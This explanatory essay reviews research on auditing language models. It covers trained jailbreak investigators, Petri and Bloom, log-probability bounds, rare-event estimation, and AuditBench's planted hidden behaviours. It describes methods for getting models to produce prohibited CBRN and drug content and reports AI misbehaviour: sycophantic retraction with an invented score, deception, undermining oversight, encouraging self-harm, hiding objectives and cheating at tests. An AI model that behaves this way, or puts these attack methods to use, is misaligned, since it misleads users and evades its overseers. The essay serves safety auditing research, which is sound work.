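Some behaviours appear only after several turns of conversation. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the target correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open. The investigator, playing a user, claimed that other sources disagreed, and the target repeated its answer. The investigator then insisted that Alexander Zverev had won. The target apologised for its "mistake" and invented a score for Zverev's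 victory.

Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter investigator on three tasks: making targets retract correct answers, violate a preference the user had stated earlier, or produce the harmful content described by the AdvBench strings. Either a program or a judge checked the sampled conversation to determine the reward. The table gives the share of successful conversations, averaged over five open targets.

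| Method | Retracted answers | Violated preferences | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test conversations | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Investigator with instructions only | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Investigator trained on past conversations | 10.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Investigator trained on the reward, one turn | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Investigator trained on the reward, two turns | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

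For retracted answers and harmful content, training on the reward made a very large difference. It took a few thousand queries per task, compared with the 140,000 conversations used for the third row. However, an auditor can reuse an investigator trained on past conversations for many goals, but has to repeat the reward training for each new goal.

Huang and colleagues conclude that training on the reward works best overall, with average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on the three tasks, taking the better of one and two turns for each target. But on the second task, which tests stated preferences, the published conversations that people had written with help from language models did better, succeeding on the three weaker targets 35% to 40% of the time. That task had only 20 test cases, so the averages are rough, but training on a judge's score doesn't always beat well-chosen tests.

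Extra turns often reduced success. Huang and colleagues suspect that longer conversations make it harder to work out which message led to the reward, since their method scores the conversation as a whole and credits every turn equally. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each turn separately, and their results improved with more turns. Their 14-billion-parameter investigator succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 with one message and on 91% with up to five. Scoring turns separately may have helped, but the extra chances also helped, since even before training the same model went from 33% with one message to 60% with five.

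Both groups' investigators settled on a narrow range of approaches. On the retraction task, one of Huang and colleagues' investigators learned to open with much the same accusation each time. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to make the wording less predictable, but neither restored a real variety of strategies. An auditor who wants variety has to reward it separately, as with the repetition trick in Li and colleagues' exact-string searches.

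### Agents that search without training

Petri and Bloom, the two Anthropic tools, do not change the investigator's weights. Petri's auditor starts from a "seed instruction", a person's description of a situation to explore. It can send messages, simulate tools, set the target's system prompt and, according to Anthropic, roll the conversation back to an earlier point. Rolling back lets it abandon an approach that isn't working without starting over, as a search algorithm can.

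After the judge scores the transcripts, people read the most interesting ones and revise the seeds. The auditor reads the target's replies to decide what to try next, so it can learn more from a refusal than from a score of zero. A target might refuse because a request looked like a test or because a detail made no sense, and each reason suggests a different next move.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) lists deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse among the behaviours the tool elicited. The seeds determine where the tool looks, so it is much less likely to find a behaviour that nobody wrote a seed for. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the conversations more realistic, because a target that recognises a test may behave differently. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, includes over 170 seeds.

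According to IT Brief Australia, Petri is meant to cover many behaviours, and Bloom is then meant to examine particular ones in detail. For example, an auditor might find a single flattering answer with Petri, then use Bloom to estimate how often the target flatters people across many scenarios.

### When the target is more capable than the investigator

The success of an investigator that works by reading and reasoning depends on its abilities. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers were open models that received instructions, the target's earlier answers and a judge's feedback, but no training against the target. Safety-trained models often refuse to attack other models, so Panfilov and colleagues first fine-tuned the attackers to stop refusing. They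 ran four attack methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries, and kept the best method for each pair.

As a measure of capability they used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve, which they fitted as

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = a + b\,\delta$$

where $s$ is the success rate, $\delta$ is the attacker's capability relative to the target's, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to that target. Success stayed high while the attacker was at least as capable as the target and fell quickly once the target was ahead.

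Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. More capable models may also have had better safety training, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Still, if the pattern holds, a weak auditor's low success rate is weak evidence of how well a strong target resists attacks. A tool such as Petri would need more capable auditor models as the models it tests become more capable.

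Training seems to loosen this limit. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model reached its 91% against GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. Huang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter investigator succeeded 89% of the time on the AdvBench goals against a target eight times its size. These studies used different goals and judges, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with Panfilov and colleagues' curve. But an investigator trained on thousands of queries to a target can exploit weaknesses that it probably wouldn't have found in a few dozen attempts.

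## What does a log-probability tell an auditor that samples do not?

Suppose an auditor wants the target to produce a particular string of twenty tokens, and under her first prompt each token has a probability of 0.5. The whole string then has a probability of 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If a second prompt raises each token's probability to 0.6, the string becomes about 38 times more likely, because all twenty probabilities increase by a factor of 1.2.

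| | Each token at 0.5 | Each token at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the string | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 27,000 |
| Log-probability | −13.9 | −10.2 |
| Chance of seeing it in 1,000 samples | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | 3.1 million | 82,000 |

Scoring the string directly shows at once that one prompt is better than the other. A thousand samples from each prompt would almost certainly contain no copy of the string, so the two prompts would look equally ineffective. Even if one copy appeared, it would give only a rough estimate of the string's probability. To measure that probability to within about 10%, the auditor needs around 100 copies, which takes 2.7 million samples for the better prompt and 105 million for the worse.

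A log-probability covers only the string the auditor supplies, so it can miss answers that nobody thought to score but that could appear in samples. If the target reasons before it answers, the string's probability also depends on the reasoning, so the auditor can't get that probability from a single pass.

### How many samples a rare behaviour takes

The same arithmetic applies to behaviours that a rubric describes. If an answer to a given prompt shows the behaviour with probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability

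$$(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour appears in an answer with probability $p$, an auditor needs about $3/p$ samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. That is about 300 samples for a behaviour that appears in one answer in a hundred, and about three million for one in a million.

An auditor who has drawn $n$ samples without a hit can turn the formula around. She sets $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solves for $p$:

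$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an auditor draws $n$ samples and none is a hit, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a hit is about $3/n$, or 0.3% for a thousand samples. Any higher probability would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version that splits the permitted error between an upper and a lower limit. The formula gives an upper limit of about $3.7/n$ at 95% confidence and $5.3/n$ at 99%, the level used in the paper's example. With no hits, the lower limit is zero however many samples the auditor draws.

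The upper limit applies to one prompt, and only if the judge misses no bad answers. A limit of 0.3% also still allows up to 3,000 bad answers in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each would average one harmful answer a day.

They also measured how much an auditor can miss by sampling only one answer. They gave each of five safety-trained open models 313 undisguised harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. A judge model graded the answers, and a score of at least 0.75 out of 1 counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

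| Target | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on greedy answers, but after 10,000 samples per request, the share of requests with at least one answer judged harmful differs by ten percentage points between them. Judge errors may explain some of the increase over greedy answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false flag. Errors must be rarer than that on Olmo's answers, since only 17.9% of requests to it had any answer flagged, but they could be more common on another model's.

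Samples and log-probabilities both depend on the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax, so values below 1 make likely tokens more likely. Nazeri and colleagues sampled the same model on the same prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Converting a log-probability from one temperature to another requires the probabilities of all the other tokens at each position, which few interfaces return.

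When a behaviour is common, samples are enough to estimate its rate, and log-probabilities would add little. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* gives high-confidence limits on the rate of harmful answers over families of prompts, including for closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4. For one family of cybercrime scenarios, the lower limit for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, was over 70%.

### Adding up the answers

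The simplest way to calculate the probability of a described behaviour is to add the probabilities of all the strings that show it. Suppose only two answers to a prompt show the behaviour, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0001 (invented numbers). The behaviour's probability is their sum, 0.001. If the auditor has found only the first answer, she still knows that the behaviour has a probability of at least 0.0009, even if it has never appeared in her samples.

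Nazeri and colleagues build their method on such sums. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, explore part of it, and add the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, and finding more such answers can only raise it. To decide which branches to explore, they compare the target's internal activations on harmful and harmless answers and use the difference to steer generation toward harmful ones. This search requires access to the target's weights. A poor search lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Computing the bound from the answers found requires only string scoring and a judge.

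They also assume that an answer stays harmful once it becomes harmful, so the probability of a harmful opening covers all its continuations. That seems reasonable for dangerous instructions, but less so for a falsehood, which the next sentence may retract.

Even after taking shared openings into account, an ordinary piece of bad advice might be worded in billions of ways, each with a minute probability. An auditor who adds up the probabilities of a few thousand wordings therefore captures almost none of the total probability of that advice.

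### The propensity bound

Transluce's propensity bound, or PRBO, avoids this problem by estimating an average over the versions instead of listing them. Chowdhury, one of its developers, announced it in June 2025 as a "variational lower bound" on the probability of a behaviour. "Variational" means that the auditor can choose any helper distribution, and a better helper gives a tighter bound. Here the helper is a proposal model $q$, which shows the behaviour much more often than the target does. It could be a copy of the target with altered activations, or with instructions to behave in the specified way.

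Let $J(y)$ be the judge's score for an answer, between 0 and 1. The quantity to bound is the target's average score on the prompt:

$$P(x) = \sum_y p_m(y \mid x)\, J(y)$$

This is the propensity when the judge answers yes or no. It also reflects severity if the judge gives graded scores, so an answer that half-fits the rubric counts for half. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes the PRBO as a lower bound on "how often and how much" responses satisfy a criterion.

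Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(y \mid x)$ turns the sum into an average over the proposal's answers:

$$P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p_m(y \mid x)\, J(y)}{q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This step is exact, provided that the proposal can write every answer that contributes to the sum. The next uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

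$$\log P(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log J(y) + \log p_m(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term comes from the judge and the last from the proposal model, both of which the auditor can run herself. Only the middle term comes from the target. The proposal model wrote the answer, so the target may never have generated it. The auditor therefore needs string scoring, which returns the log-probability the target assigns to text she supplies.

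In the example with two answers, suppose the judge gives both a score of 1 and the proposal chooses each answer half the time. The ratios of target to proposal probability are 0.0009/0.5 = 0.0018 and 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Their average is 0.001, the true value. Their logarithms are −6.32 and −8.52, which average −7.42, so the bound is 0.0006, below the true value.

The gap measures how far the proposal is from the target's own habits. When the target does show the behaviour, it gives the first answer nine times out of ten. This 90–10 split is the true conditional distribution, $p^*(y) = p_m(y \mid x)\,J(y)/P(x)$, and the shortfall in the logarithm is exactly

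$$\log P(x) - \text{bound} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p^*(y)}\right]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p^*$ to $q$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Here it is 0.51, the difference between the logarithms of 0.001 and 0.0006. If the proposal also chose the first answer nine times out of ten, both ratios would be 0.001 and the gap would be zero.

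A proposal that always writes the first answer gives a bound of 0.0009, which is higher than the even split's. The bound falls further when a proposal writes things the target wouldn't than when it leaves out some things the target would. But if the target spread the behaviour evenly over a million wordings, a proposal that wrote only one of them would give a bound a million times too low, while one that wrote them all equally often would give the exact value.

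An exact-string objective is the propensity bound with a proposal that always writes the same text. If that text fully satisfies the rubric, the judge's term and the proposal's term are both zero, leaving only $\log p_m(y \mid x)$. Li and colleagues' two-stage method for rubrics was close to this case. Both that method and the propensity bound score strings to search for a described behaviour, so the type of objective doesn't determine what access an auditor needs.

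### What the bound found, and where it can mislead

Transluce used the bound mainly as a reward for training investigators. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce co-founder Schwettmann (2025) explains that very rare behaviours gave almost no reward signal, and that sampling from a separate proposal model made the reward smoother.

Transluce trained investigators in this way to write realistic prompts for the open-weight models Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to Transluce's summary, the investigators found concerning behaviours that were previously unknown, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. For example, Qwen 2.5 14B recommended self-injury to a user with writer's block. These findings show that the search can uncover serious problems, but not how much the bound contributed. Measuring that would require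 a comparison with the same training on a judge's score alone.

Once an investigator has found a good prompt, the auditor may no longer need the bound. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of strange behaviour in six newer open-weight models, and estimated how common each was by sampling many answers. Some appeared in 1% of answers and others consistently. A thousand samples can place a 1% rate between roughly 0.4% and 1.6%. Log-probabilities help most earlier in the search, when the behaviour is still too rare to measure by sampling.

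If any of the proposal's answers scores exactly zero, the logarithm of that score is minus infinity, which makes the bound useless. The judge therefore has to give failures a small positive score, or the proposal has to avoid failing. The inequality also holds only for the true average over the proposal's answers, which an auditor can only estimate. In the two-answer example, five draws from the even split would all be the first answer about one time in 32, and the auditor would then compute 0.0018, almost double the true probability. A bound estimated from a handful of answers needs an error margin, unlike Nazeri and colleagues' sums.

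A bound may be low because the behaviour is rare or because the proposal expresses it in a style the target almost never uses. If the proposal writes bad advice in pirate slang, the target will assign those answers a tiny probability even if it often gives the same advice in plain English. The bound can therefore show that a behaviour has at least a certain probability, but a low bound cannot show that the behaviour is rare.

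To get an upper bound, the auditor could in principle average the same logarithms over answers drawn from $p^*$ instead of from the proposal, which gives a value at or above the truth (0.0014 in the example). But the direct way to draw from $p^*$ is to sample the target until it shows the behaviour, and her original problem was that a rare behaviour takes too many samples to appear. She could also add up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtract the total from 1, but each long answer is so unlikely that she would have to list an astronomical number of them before the remainder became small.

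An auditor can combine log-probabilities with samples to bound a behaviour's probability from both sides. If the auditor in the example had also drawn 1,000 samples without seeing the behaviour, she could put its probability between 0.0006, the lower bound from the log-probabilities, and 0.003, the upper bound from the samples.

### Estimating the probability itself

An auditor who wants an estimate instead of a bound can skip Jensen's inequality and average the ratios directly. This is importance sampling, a long-established way to study rare events. The average is correct in expectation, but a few very large ratios can dominate it, so a bad proposal distribution usually gives an estimate that is too low and occasionally one that is far too high.

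Angell and colleagues obtained their proposals by steering the target. They took the average difference between its activations on safe and unsafe examples and added it to the target's activations as it generated text. Because a heavily steered model writes unlike the target, they could mix its token probabilities with the target's, or have it write only the first few tokens and let the unmodified target finish. In the second case, the later tokens' probabilities are the same under both models and cancel out of the ratio. An automatic search chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

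Estimates from 1,000 steered answers per request agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples for most requests. The method reportedly needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and can estimate a probability around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. Counting is a weak check on the estimates for rare behaviours. If a behaviour has a probability of one in 10,000, it will appear once on average in 10,000 samples, but often not at all or twice. For much rarer behaviours, the only evidence that the estimates are right is their agreement with counts for more common behaviours.

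Importance sampling doesn't require access to a model's weights unless the proposal is built by steering. Angell and colleagues name prompting and fine-tuning as other ways to build one, and an auditor who can score strings with the target model could use a separate open model as the proposal. Goodfire, an interpretability company, exaggerates the difference between a model's logits before and after its final training, so that finding rare side effects of that training takes fewer samples. The exaggeration changes how often these behaviours occur, so an auditor still has to reweight the samples or return to the original model to estimate their real frequency. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models* (2024) uses sequential Monte Carlo, a method that develops many partial answers in parallel and concentrates on the promising ones. The paper lists automated red-teaming among its applications.

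One form of rare-event estimation can work without the target's log-probabilities. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted methods that physicists use to study unlikely changes in molecules. Their target was TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. They asked, among other things, how often it writes something very hard to read, and scored each story with a readability formula $\phi(y)$.

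They start from one story, cut it at some point and generate a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, with a preference for versions that are harder to read. Over many steps, this produces stories from a tilted distribution:

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}\, p_m(y \mid x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the direction and strength of the preference. They repeat the process at several strengths and reweight all the stories together to recover the original model's probabilities. In the weights, $p_m$ cancels and only the scores and some constants remain, which the samples themselves can supply. If the target also writes the new endings, its probabilities cancel from the accept-or-reject rule as well.

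An auditor could therefore, at least in theory, estimate rare behaviour without log-probabilities, by using prefilling to restart the target from the middle of its own answers and scoring the results with a graded judge. This would take a very large number of generations, since each step changes only part of one answer. Dorman and colleagues chose a tiny model partly because they could generate millions of samples from it, and they expect that applying the approach to industry-standard models will take collaboration among many experts. The judge would also need to score some failed answers higher than others, because otherwise the scores could not guide the process towards the rare behaviour.

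### From one prompt to many

Even an exact probability applies only to the prompt the auditor tested. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. To predict how a model will behave in use, an auditor has to consider variation in prompts as well as in answers.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this second kind of chance. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. They estimated how often a random input, such as a string of Python code or a jumble of English words, would lead the model to output a particular token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of input, and tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.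 To find the true values, they ran each model on more than four billion inputs. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, with the target's gradients guiding the search for inputs that favour the token. The other two extrapolated from ordinary inputs. The simpler one recorded the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit on each input, fitted a bell curve to the gaps, and calculated how often the gap should close. Samples don't reveal the size of this gap, because a token whose logit is just below the highest and one whose logit is far below it are equally absent from the output. The more elaborate method split the model's internal values into two parts, assumed that the parts vary independently, and combined every first part with every second part, so that n real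 examples produced n² artificial ones.

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted their outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation. Importance sampling fails if its search doesn't find an input that triggers the behaviour, while extrapolation can in principle give an estimate without one.

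Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, moved from single tokens to broader behaviours and from toy models to Claude 3 and 3.5. They estimate the probability that each query in a modest test set produces the behaviour, and take the largest. This maximum usually rises as the set grows, and if it rises regularly, they can extend the trend to orders of magnitude more queries than they tested. For example, with invented numbers, a test set might contain no query above 1%, yet extending the trend could give a forecast that some query among ten million would reach 50%. If they instead counted how often the behaviour appeared in a few samples per query, they would usually get zero for every query and have no trend to extend.

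Angell and colleagues used their own estimates in a similar forecast and could predict both the average and the worst harm on held-out queries. Such forecasts assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. An investigator's prompts don't meet that condition, because the investigator is trained to write prompts that succeed. As Schwettmann notes, finding the situations that bring out a behaviour doesn't show how likely those situations are in the real world, and an auditor needs real user data or a convincing simulation of users to estimate that.

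## Do auditors with more access find more?

More access has helped auditors in some experiments and made no difference in others. Few of these experiments changed only the access, so other differences may also have affected the results.

The most direct comparison for log-probabilities is a September 2025 study by Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt of Transluce. They chose 48 prohibited tasks, all requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, explosives or illegal drugs. They then trained a single investigator model, Llama-3.1 8B, on all the tasks together to write prompts that would get other models to comply.

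They tried two rewards, the judge's score alone and the propensity bound, which also requires string scoring. Their proposal model for the bound was the target itself with the start of its reasoning prefilled. They could compute the bound for only one of the models they trained against, GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

The table compares two investigators that trained on GPT-oss-20b alone, one with each reward. Transluce then tried their prompts on other models.

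| Model attacked | Trained with the propensity bound | Trained with the judge's score only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b (the training target) | 90% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 26% |

A task's success rate here is the chance that at least one of a fixed number of attempts works, so the percentages depend on how many attempts Transluce allowed. Transluce's summary sentence also combines figures from the two runs, and neither investigator achieved all of those results.

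On GPT-oss-20b, access to log-probabilities made no measurable difference, but both investigators scored close to the maximum, which left little room for either reward to show an advantage. A better test would use a target on which an investigator trained with only the judge scores lower.

The bound led only on models that neither investigator had trained against, by 40 percentage points on GPT-4.1 and 16 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Claude Sonnet 4 it trailed by eight points, a difference of only about four tasks out of 48.

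These gaps nearly vanished when Transluce added GPT-4.1 to the reward. GPT-4.1 is closed, so its part of the reward could only be a judge's score of its responses. This suggests that samples from a second model can make up for missing log-probabilities from the first, at least if the auditor wants prompts that work widely.

Transluce also trained investigators directly on closed models, using only the judge's score as the reward. They succeeded on 95% of tasks against GPT-4.1, 92% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 46% against GPT-5-main. The investigator trained with GPT-oss-20b's log-probabilities succeeded on 18% against Sonnet 4. The two Sonnet 4 results come from investigators with different training targets as well as different rewards, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of log-probabilities. But for auditing Sonnet 4, training on its sampled outputs worked far better than training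 with log-probabilities from a different model.

The success of the judge-only reward surprised Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt, because the same kind of reward had done much worse than the bound in Transluce's earlier work on self-harm. They suggest that the 48 tasks formed a natural curriculum, in which the investigator succeeds first on the easier tasks and what it learns there helps it with the harder ones. An investigator that starts with one very rare behaviour has no easy successes to learn from.

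### A harder target and repeated runs

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) later tested both points in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. They took 47 of Transluce's 48 tasks, trained investigators on eight and tested on the other 39. They used two open-weight targets, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, and a newer investigator, Qwen3.5-9B. They ran each setting with three different random seeds.

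They compared the bound and judge-only training with their own method, which starts with a version of the target that rarely refuses. They make this version by training a small set of extra weights, then reduce the influence of those weights as the investigator improves, until only the original target is left. The reward is always the judge's score, so this method needs the target's weights but not its log-probabilities.

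The table gives the success rate of single attempts on the 39 held-out tasks, averaged over the three runs. GPT-oss-120b graded all the answers, including its own, by a strict rubric, and only a perfect score counted as a success.

| Reward and training target | Access needed for training | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, original target | Samples | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Judge's score, weakened target first | Samples and weights | 44.2% | 54.3% |
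| Propensity bound | Samples, weights and log-probabilities | 60.0% | 62.8% |

The bound outperformed judge-only training by six points on GPT-oss-120b, a modest gain for the extra access, and by 53 points on Gemma. Computing the bound required access to the weights in this study only because Burzyński and colleagues used the weakened target as the proposal model. With a prefilled proposal like Transluce's, access to string scoring and prefilling would have been enough.

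The Gemma result also shows how unreliable a single training run can be. Two of the three judge-only runs had essentially no success, so the third must have averaged about 21%. An auditor who did only one run could have concluded that judge-only training fails completely or that it works fairly often, depending on the run. Transluce's gaps of 16 or 27 points between two investigators deserve some caution for the same reason.

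Burzyński and colleagues gave the judge-only investigator light training against refusing, because Qwen otherwise often refused to write the prompts. The other two methods started from the unmodified model, which put them at a disadvantage, but the bound still led on Gemma.

They also trained separate investigators for single tasks, and for these the bound mostly failed. They picked tasks where thousands of attempts without reinforcement learning had all failed against the original target, but where a weakened version of the target readily complied. They used four such tasks for GPT-oss-120b and four for Gemma. They tested Gemma both with and without reasoning, which gave 12 combinations of task and target.

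Training with the bound had some success on one of the 12, averaging 10% across three runs that ranged from 0% to 29%. Judge-only training against the original target also succeeded on one, at 16%. Starting with a weakened target gave the highest average on each of the 12, although these averages ranged from below 1% to 61%.

This surprised Burzyński and colleagues, since the bound was designed for rare behaviour. They noticed that the investigator often still refused to write prompts at the end of training, and they looked more closely at one task on which all three runs had failed. First training the investigator not to refuse led to some success in only one of three runs. Making each group of prompts four times larger led to no success.

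The results fit Transluce's explanation, though the bound also seems to need a range of tasks. They don't prove it, because the single tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so both the number of tasks and their difficulty changed. Training an investigator on one easy task, or on eight equally hard ones, would help separate the two effects.

Auditors with access to the weights got very different results depending on how they used them. On the hardest individual tasks, log-probabilities helped little, while weakening the target and then restoring it produced results that neither of the other methods matched.

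### Reading and changing activations

Access to a model's weights also lets an auditor inspect its activations or alter them while it writes. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues compared such tools with others in AuditBench. Unlike in Transluce's task, the agent doesn't know which behaviour it is looking for and has to name it, not just bring it out.

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model always flatters the user. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In every configuration it could chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most it also had one extra tool. At the end it made up to ten guesses, and the run succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted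 behaviour.

With 16 runs per model and tool, each figure below rests on 896 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion, used directly | The agent writes the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads transcripts from an earlier Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |
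| Prefilling with a helper model | The helper writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| User-turn sampling with a helper model | The target writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The target continues raw text, without any chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't use the target's internals, and Sheshadri and colleagues call them black-box. But they require more access than sending messages and reading replies. Prefilling sets part of the answer in advance, and the other two require control over the markers that indicate who is speaking. Their success shows what an auditor can do without activations, but not necessarily what she can do through an ordinary chat interface.

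The helper model also accounts for most of the gain. With the same access to the target, text completion gave about 35% when the agent wrote the inputs itself and 58% when a helper wrote them. In two thirds of runs, agents offered the version without a helper never used it. An auditor who compared only the 35% figure with a white-box tool's result would have concluded that text completion was useless.

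The white-box tools had no comparable helper to generate inputs. Three of the five analysed the target's activations on 50 generic prompts and passed on what seemed meaningful. The other two steered the target while it answered the agent's own questions. Because the white-box and black-box tools differed both in access and in how much work they did for the agent, the experiment can't show which kind of access is better in principle. It also provides no evidence about log-probabilities, since none of the 12 tools let the agent score a string of its choice.

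### The effect of how a behaviour was planted

Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. Sheshadri and colleagues found that before any further training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. After the stronger method, both rates fell to 2% or less.

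These differences in training affected the success rates more than most tools did. With the weaker method, white-box tools raised average success on the document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9% and left it at about 34% on the conversation-trained ones. With the stronger method, they lowered success by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the conversation-trained ones. Over all 56 models, the white-box tools therefore did about as well on average as chat alone. Without honesty steering, which lowered that average, the other four would be about three points ahead of chat alone.

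Text completion with a helper worked in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models after the weaker method, and in 82.6% after the stronger one. Its overall success rate was 58%, and half the benchmark's models are conversation-trained, so it worked in only about 31% of runs on those. A model that learned about itself from documents apparently writes more such documents when it continues raw text. This is useful if a real model picked up its behaviour in the same way, but nobody knows in advance whether it did.

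On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. If a competent deceiver is more like these models than the easy ones, neither kind of access has been shown to help much.

An extra tool can lower success, even though the agent is free to ignore it, because agents followed false leads. Honesty-steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the others, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool shows and what an agent does with it the "tool-to-agent gap".

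Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret, helped agents audit one model but not another. The first model had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. On one version of it, the chat-only agent found this scepticism in one run of 16, and the agent with sparse autoencoders found it in eight, because it saw features about regulation and then asked about that subject. The second model cheats at programming tests. The sparse autoencoders showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

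Auditors didn't need to see activations even to succeed on regulation, since prefilling with a helper found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that was nice to Anthropic researchers. User-turn sampling found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

All these models are narrow fine-tunes with planted behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such behaviours may be easier to audit than ones that arise on their own. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect helpers to matter less as agents improve.

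### Access to the training data

In an earlier auditing game with people, access seemed to matter much more. Four teams looked for the hidden objective of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the fourth, with only an API, did not. All three succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that revealed the objective. One team without access is a very small sample, and the teams consisted of different people. Still, access to the training data seems to have been decisive, and few outside auditors ever have it.

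In July 2025 Anthropic set an AI agent the same task. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was settling on an early idea and sticking to it. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Access was the same in both cases, so the whole increase came from more attempts and better use of what those attempts found. Anthropic also reports that the data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning, which is evidence that access helps. Interpretability tools helped far less on AuditBench, but the agents there had no training data to search. A feature that is hard to interpret by itself may be clearer alongside the training document that produced it.

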